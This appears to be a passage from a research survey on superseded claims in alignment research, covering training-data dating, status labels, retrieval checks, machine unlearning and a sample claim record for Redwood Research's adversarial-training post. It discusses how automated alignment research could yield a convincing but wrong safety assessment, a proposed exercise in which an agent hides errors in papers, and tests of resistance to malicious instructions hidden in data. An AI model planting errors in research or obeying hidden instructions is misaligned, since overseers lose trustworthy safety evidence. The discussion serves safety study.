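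Background claims are also hard for the system to correct. The agents wrote 1,601 short papers, and an outdated explanation of why models flatter people could appear in the motivation sections of many of them without affecting any score. If such papers reach the web, later models will train on the old explanation many more times than its original author stated it.

### Errors that reviewers share

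Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make a broader argument about mistakes of this kind in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research to show that the next generation is safe. They argue that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

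Individual results could contain errors that reviewers miss. Each result could also be reasonable on its own, but people could combine them as though they were independent. The paper's example is ten studies that all find a new model safe but share an assumption about how models behave. If that assumption is wrong, all ten studies can be wrong. Sources of shared error include the agents' weights, training data and training process, and the reviewers' own biases.

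Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has errors too, but expect agents' errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would make, produce more work than people can check carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. Many sciences correct such errors by testing their claims. For example, experiments and a better theory led physicists to give up the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. But if an AI company trusts a wrong safety assessment, it may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

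This argument applies only partly to superseded claims. Agents trained on the same old posts could easily share a superseded claim, and a reviewer who learned the field from those posts wouldn't find it strange. But such claims are an easier problem than the ones that worry Bowkis and colleagues most, because somebody has already found the error and written it down. The hard part of checking the natural latents theorem is knowing that there is something to look up, because the check doesn't take fine judgement once you have Lorell's post.

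Chen and colleagues reply to the broader argument in their paper. They chose failures with existing benchmarks so that they could judge methods by test results rather than people's opinions, and they accept that their results may not extend to research without such tests. This is a fair answer for training methods, but it depends on having several good benchmarks. When they scored a team on just one test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in data, its best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that test, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two related tests that the team hadn't seen.

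Another objection is that human groups have the same weakness. Five people in one laboratory may well share a reading list and a supervisor who missed the correction. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to think that agents' errors would be more alike than people's, but they don't measure the difference. An exercise they suggest could be adapted to measure it. In the exercise, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them. For superseded claims, one could put one outdated entry in the librarians' survey, leave the correction where a web search could find it, and count how many of the five automated researchers rely on the entry. Five people could take the same test.

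## Ways to mark, reorder or remove superseded claims

Developers of an alignment research assistant can deal with a superseded claim before, during or after training, or when the assistant looks something up. Some of these options require more knowledge than others. Labeling a text with its date requires only knowing when it was written, but removing a claim from a trained model requires the exact claim and many ways of asking about it.

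| Option | What it changes | What someone has to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Date every document | The text beside each document | When its author wrote it |
| Train on recent material last | The order of training | When each author wrote |
| Add a status label | The text beside each document | Which documents contain superseded claims |
| Put the correction in the text | The document itself | The old claim and its replacement |
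| Drop documents | The contents of the training set | Which documents to drop |
| Check status at retrieval | What the model reads before answering | The status on the day of the question |
| Remove the claim after training | The model's weights | The claim, in many wordings |

### Dates and order

Adding dates is the easiest option. In the experiments with invented biographies, dates on shuffled text taught models which answer belonged to which year, and putting recent undated text in chronological order at the end of training fixed most answers to undated questions. A developer can do both without judging who was right, so mistakes do limited harm. A wrong date may give a model a false idea of what people believed in 2023, but it doesn't label a valid result as wrong.

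For the same reason, neither gives a model grounds to prefer a correction that few people repeat. They suit forecasts better than theorems.

### Warnings and corrections in the text

A status label is more direct, but the closest experiment suggests that it may not work. Slocum and colleagues, who trained models to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, also put warnings at the top of some of their synthetic documents. They tried a statement that the document was false, a description of it as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", and several sentences listing which parts were false. None of the three reduced belief, except in claims that contradict basic knowledge. Only an instruction to pretend that the claim was true fully prevented belief, and only when the training text was formatted as a chat.

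This is evidence against the simplest remedy, adding a line at the top of an old post saying it is out of date. But the synthetic documents all asserted the same false claim, and the warnings didn't supply the true one. The experiment with meaningless tags suggests that a label can work if other training text shows the labeled claims to be wrong.

Putting the correction beside the claim gives the model another answer to learn. None of the training experiments covered here tests this on research claims, so the best evidence comes from prompting, where the larger models in Gracia's test almost always chose the labelled correction. Another advantage is that copies of the text tend to include the correction.

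In May 2022 the AI safety group Redwood Research published *High-stakes alignment via adversarial training* on the Alignment Forum. It later added a note at the top saying the tone was "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results". The note also appears in BlueDot Impact's audio version for people taking courses on AI safety.

The note tells readers that they can find the follow-up results "here", but the link is lost when software reduces the page to plain text. A model trained on this copy could learn that the authors had second thoughts but not what they were. A correction in the text therefore has to state the new claim in words, even if it also has a link.

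### Dropping documents

A developer could instead leave outdated documents out. This doesn't rely on the model responding to labels, but it also loses everything else in those documents.

Even retracted papers are poor candidates for automatic deletion. Gracia counted the reasons given for retracting papers that his software matched to the peS2o collection. A notice can give several reasons, and 27% of notices cited errors or unreliable results, 11% plagiarism and 10% duplicate publication. A plagiarised or duplicated finding may still be correct.

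Removing the original document from a corpus leaves copies of its claims elsewhere in the corpus. Gracia found 124 errors in EU law that had been corrected but still appeared in a large web dataset. For 113 of them, the copies were outside the EU's own websites. Similarly, removing a well-known alignment post will leave its claims in other people's summaries and quotations.

Replacing a superseded document is sometimes better than deleting it. The EU publishes consolidated versions of its laws that include corrections, yet the legal dataset EurlexResources contains the texts as first published. Of the 2,082 corrections that Gracia could test in the dataset, 95.5% were missing. For forum posts, the nearest equivalent is to fetch a fresh copy before each training run, which would pick up any notes that authors have added to their own posts but not corrections made in other people's posts.

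### Checking at retrieval

Users of a commercial assistant can't change its training, but they or its provider can check documents before the model reads them. Tay recommends that builders of academic search tools regularly download the Retraction Watch database and exclude retracted papers by default. Scopus AI, a research assistant built on a large citation database, already appears to do this.

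Tay suggests a second mode, for questions about the history of a subject, that includes retracted papers and marks them clearly. Ordinary software would add the mark to each citation, so it would appear even if the language model left it out. The model would also get the retraction notice. If a user uploads a PDF, the software could extract its DOI and look up the paper's status.

The first mode protects people reading about a topic in general, but someone who already has a retracted paper and wants to check whether it is still valid may find nothing and go on trusting it. Tay had great difficulty getting SciSpace to find the less famous of his two retracted papers. He had to search for its title and then filter by year and journal, and he suspects that some tools push retracted papers far down the results. An alignment assistant should probably use the second mode, because its users will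 often start from an old claim they have already read.

This is also the easiest option to undo. If someone marks a valid claim as superseded, correcting the record takes effect with the next question, whereas a model trained on the mistake stays affected by it. But there is no downloadable database like Retraction Watch for forum posts.

### Removing a claim after training

Machine unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never learned something. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, August 2026) tested whether unlearning works on scientific claims or only on particular questions about them.

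The team took papers from Dolma, a public training collection, and had GPT-5 extract up to five claims from each. The final test covers 170 claims from computer science, 127 from medicine and 141 from papers that were later retracted. GPT-5 wrote eight questions about each claim, two in each of four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and judging whether one statement explains another. The team kept the questions that OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, could answer, and divided them into two sets that cover the same claims in different words. If unlearning with one set removes the claim itself, the model should also fail the questions in the other set.

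Further questions measured damage to nearby knowledge. Some covered other details of the same paper, and some came from a paper that it cites.

The simplest method, gradient difference, repeatedly changes the weights θ by

θ′ = θ − η w_r ∇L_retain + η w_f ∇L_forget.

L_retain is the model's loss on the answers it should keep, and L_forget is its loss on the answers it should forget. ∇ gives the direction in which each loss rises fastest, η is the step size, and w_r and w_f weight the two losses. Each step lowers L_retain and raises L_forget.

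Raising a loss without limit can wreck a model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) therefore minimises

−(2/β) log σ(β log(p₀/p)),

where p is the probability that the model now gives to the unwanted answer, p₀ is the probability before unlearning, β controls how sharply the penalty changes, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Once p is far below p₀, the penalty is close to zero and training stops pushing. The team also tested SimNPO, which doesn't compare the model with its earlier self, and versions of both that included ordinary training on the answers to keep. They ran the methods on OLMo 3 and on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In some runs they changed all the weights, and in others they trained only a small add-on.

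These are the percentages of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning with the first set of questions. MMLU is a general knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. NPO here includes training on the answers to keep.

| Model, method and claims | Questions used for unlearning | Same claims, other questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, gradient difference, computer science | 94 → 58 | 89 → 88 | 59 → 56 |
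| OLMo, gradient difference, medicine | 79 → 36 | 66 → 61 | 59 → 57 |
| OLMo, gradient difference, retracted papers | 88 → 45 | 85 → 78 | 59 → 59 |
| Llama, NPO, computer science | 94 → 70 | 78 → 86 | 65 → 63 |
| Llama, NPO, medicine | 72 → 27 | 56 → 15 | 65 → 47 |
| Llama, NPO, retracted papers | 85 → 33 | 76 → 13 | 65 → 51 |

In the first four rows, the model got worse at the questions used for unlearning but could still answer most of the others. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress particular wordings. The gap was largest for true-or-false questions about computer science. After unlearning with gradient difference, OLMo got 67% of them wrong in the set used for unlearning and none wrong in the other set.

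The last two rows don't fit that conclusion. Llama lost both sets of answers, but it also lost 14 to 17 points of general knowledge. When the researchers swapped the sets, its MMLU score fell to 43% with the medical claims and 56% with the retracted papers. In one milder case, OLMo unlearned the second set of questions about retracted papers by gradient difference. Its score on the first set dropped from 88% to 55% and its MMLU score fell by less than three points, but its score on questions about the cited papers dropped from 87% to 68%. So when these methods affected the claim itself, they usually damaged other knowledge too.

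Unlearning does much more damage when the model isn't also trained on the answers it should keep. With NPO alone, OLMo's MMLU score fell from 59% to 39% after it unlearned the first set of computer science questions, and to 28%, barely better than guessing, after the second.

Low scores aren't always a sign of forgetting. After one run on the retracted papers, Llama answered only 2% of the targeted questions correctly. Most of the questions offer two to four answers, so a model that had forgotten the material would score higher by guessing. Llama must have been avoiding the right answer or failing to reply in the expected form. In sample outputs, all five methods changed OLMo's answer to a true statement from "True" to "False". If the unlearned claim were false, the same change would look like success, but the model would not have learned what replaced the claim.

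Claims from papers with few citations tended to be easier to unlearn across both sets, perhaps because less of the training data repeats them. An obscure theorem from a forum might therefore be easier to remove than a well-known mistake. The models were small, and the study didn't test methods that target a claim's internal representation.

*ScienceMeter* (2025) measures how many of a model's correct claims stay correct after an update. It divides the failures into loss, where the model no longer has the knowledge, and distortion, where it now gets the claim wrong, and treats distortion as worse. It also measures how many new claims the model learns and whether the update helps with claims from future papers. An alignment test would need one more category, for whether the assistant can still report that people once believed the old claim.

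Editing methods also try to insert a replacement for the superseded claim, but many edits may damage the model's other abilities. *Moir* (2026) reports that its models kept 79.9% accuracy on a test of school mathematics after 20,000 edits, compared with 10.9% for baselines that used Wikipedia text to decide what to preserve. That is much less damage, but a model can do well at mathematics without making good use of the edited facts.

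Slocum and colleagues tested that second question on an earlier method, AlphaEdit, which changes single links such as the one between cake baking and 350°F. AlphaEdit often implanted one consequence of a claim without the rest, and supplying more rewordings didn't reliably help. They found complicated claims especially hard to express with a short subject and a short object. Lorell's corrected theorem, with its two divergences and new bound, would be a difficult case.

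Their own method, training on synthetic documents, worked much better, and a developer could use it for true corrections. The 40,000 documents for one false claim cost about $80 to write with one small model and $16 with another. For plausible claims, fewer documents repeated more often worked about as well. The trained model brought up its new belief too often in loosely related conversations, but mixing in ordinary web text reduced this problem. The method adds a correction without removing the old claim, and nobody seems to have tried it on alignment research.

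### A record for one claim

Most of these options depend on a list of superseded claims. The Redwood Research post is a good example for testing what an entry should contain, because its authors were unusually open about changing their minds.

The team trained a classifier to reject any continuation of a story in which someone gets hurt, as practice for preventing rare, catastrophic failures in future AI systems. Contractors used software that suggested replacement words to look for injuries the classifier would miss, and the team trained the classifier on what they found. After this adversarial training, the contractors needed 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13.

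About four months later came Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team now suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise these particular attacks. They said that they regretted "giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished". A record for the central claim could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
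| Exact claim | "After training on several thousand adversarial examples, classifiers become significantly harder to break" |
| Date asserted | May 5, 2022 |
| Status | Qualified by its authors, not withdrawn |
| Date of status | Mid-September 2022 (the note on the original post has no date) |
| Author of status | Redwood Research |
| Replacement | The gain may be mostly specific to the attacks used in training. Link to *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* |
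| Still valid | The time to find a failure with the tools rose from 13 to 26 minutes |
| Dissent | A commenter called a doubling "still pretty substantial" but doubted that the techniques had substantially increased robustness, because the first doubling is probably the cheapest. An author replied that the team had made "some real progress on the defense side". |

The status needs careful wording because the team also wrote that it hadn't demonstrated a negative result, since poor training choices might explain the failure. An assistant that read only "superseded" might tell a user that adversarial training doesn't work, which the team never concluded.

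A single label for the whole post would be wrong about most of it. The 13 and 26 minutes are measurements and still stand, while the ideas for future work are proposals, which are neither true nor false. The subsection on conceptual questions has its own note, in which the team members say they "no longer completely stand by" their claims. The post also calculates that finding a failure with the tools took about 1,000 times less effort than checking random samples. A commenter objected that people without the tools would also beat random sampling, and when the team tested this, the tools made contractors only twice as fast as they were without them. The original figure is still correct as a comparison with random sampling, but it's easy to misread as the benefit of the tools.

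Gracia found that a French version of an EU directive requires people to keep certain records for at least one year, while the official correction changes this to two years. A model should not be trained to treat the entire directive as unreliable because of one wrong number.

Claim-level records take more work, and someone still has to attach them to the text. A practical compromise is to store the record separately and use it to add a short note beside the relevant sentence, as Redwood did for its subsection.

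### What existing records supply

Crossref, the largest agency that registers DOIs, already publishes part of such a record. An update entry gives the DOI of the affected work, the type of update, its date, and whether the information came from the publisher or from Retraction Watch. Anyone can download these entries for free.

The Retraction Watch file has more detail. According to the documentation in Crossref's *Retraction Watch*, it lists the reasons for a retraction and the dates and identifiers of both the paper and the notice. It also labels each notice as a retraction, correction, expression of concern or reinstatement. Retraction Watch updates the file every working day but covers corrections less thoroughly than retractions. The file has no column for the claim that failed or for what replaced it, although someone could record either in the free-text notes.

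Detail can be lost when another service copies these records. Hauschke and Nazarovets (2024), in *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex*, found that the research index had reduced every kind of update to one true-or-false field, "is_retracted", so even a correction set it to true. One paper wrongly marked as retracted had introduced a standard PCR test for the virus behind COVID-19 and had received only minor corrections. OpenAlex fixed about 2,300 records after Hauschke and Nazarovets reported the problem, but the errors had been there for three months and other services had copied them.

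arXiv keeps each version of a preprint with its date, and authors can add a comment about what changed. But the version number goes up by one whether the new version corrects a typing error or overturns the main result, so readers have to compare the texts. One of the Redwood authors announced an updated version of their paper with the follow-up experiments. Someone who saw only that a second version existed wouldn't know that the team had also changed its mind about what the first one showed.

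If a forum keeps an edit history that software can read, that history could supply the date and old wording of a changed sentence. It wouldn't show a reply on another site or a correction the author never made. Informal writing mostly lacks a standard way to state that one particular claim replaces another, or that somebody disagrees with it.

Internet standards have the best existing model for marking superseded claims. The RFC Editor, which publishes the standards, lists errors in individual passages in a form that software can read, and marks some of these errata as verified. One corrects a rule in which "larger" should have been "smaller". But listing an error doesn't correct existing copies of the passage. Gracia searched a sample of web text for the faulty passages from 2,321 verified errata and found 60 of them in pages copied more than a month after someone reported the error. He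 also found the corrected passage in a later page for only two of those 60.

### Who decides what is superseded

Every method except adding dates and changing the order of the text requires someone to decide which claims no longer hold. In law and in journals, an institution has the authority to decide this. Alignment researchers have no such institution, and they disagree about basic questions, including whether some of the field's best-known methods show anything. If one group assigned the labels, models might learn its opinions as settled facts, and users would have no way to tell.

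A labeller that is usually right would still make many mistakes, because most claims aren't superseded. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are superseded, and that a labeller is right 90% of the time about both kinds. It catches 45 of the 50. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 valid claims. Only 45 of its 140 flags are right, or 32%. If a is the labeller's accuracy and b is the share of claims that are superseded, the share of correct flags is

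ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

With the same 50 claims, the labeller would have to be right 95% of the time for half its flags to be correct. At 99% accuracy, 84% of its flags would be correct.

The models that Thelwall tested make the opposite mistake. The best of them recognised 18% of retracted papers, and the models as a group very rarely flagged a valid one. At roughly those rates, a labeller would catch 9 of the 50 superseded claims and wrongly flag about one claim that isn't superseded. Most of its flags would be correct, but it would leave 41 superseded claims unmarked.

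Which labeller is better depends on the use. In the invented collection with 70 passages for an outdated answer and 30 for the current one, the 90% labeller would mark 63 of the 70 and wrongly mark 3 of the 30, if it judged each passage separately. That would leave 27 unmarked passages for the current answer and 7 for the outdated one. The cautious labeller would mark only about 13 of the 70, so unmarked passages for the outdated answer would still outnumber those for the current one. A labeller with many false alarms might therefore help more in training, though it would also wrongly mark 95 valid claims elsewhere.

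Authors could set the status of their own claims, which is one answer to the worry about authority. This works well for forecasts and research priorities, but not for claims about neural networks, which only evidence can settle. Many authors also never update their claims. They may have left the field, still believe the claim, or prefer not to draw attention to a mistake.

Scholarly publishing has the same weakness, with publishers in place of authors. According to the European Association of Science Editors' notice *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023), Crossref had about 14,000 retractions when it bought the Retraction Watch database, which had 43,000. Together they held around 50,000 distinct retractions. Crossref's own records covered less than a third of these, even though publishers had a standard way to report a retraction.

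Another reply is that a record needn't settle the dispute. It could state that Cammarata once accepted the usual reading of the evidence for superposition but now rejects it, and that others still accept it. An assistant could pass this on without taking a side. This seems right for open questions, but it would be silly to call a theorem "disputed" after its authors have accepted a counterexample. The record should therefore give the reason for each objection as well as the objector's name. Such a record would be long, and the experiments with web addresses and quality scores suggest that adding more labels can cancel out the benefit of each. It would be more useful at retrieval than at the top of every training document.

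Human review can remove many false alarms, and the reviewer needs to read only the 140 flagged claims, not the other 860. If the reviewer is also right 90% of the time, and makes mistakes independently of the labeller, about 40 correct flags and 10 wrong ones remain, so 80% of the flags are right. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a reviewer who learned the field from the same old posts may miss the same corrections. The reviewer also wouldn't see the five superseded claims that the labeller failed to flag.

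The choice between marking and dropping claims matters most when the label is wrong. Dropping everything that the 90% accurate labeller flagged would remove a tenth of the valid claims, and users could not find out that they had existed. Marking the claims instead would let users still read and defend them. Even a correct label may need reversing. Journals sometimes reinstate retracted papers, and Retraction Watch has a category for these cases.

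A developer could reasonably have removed the post on deterministic natural latents from a training corpus after its proof failed, but its authors later proved the same result another way.
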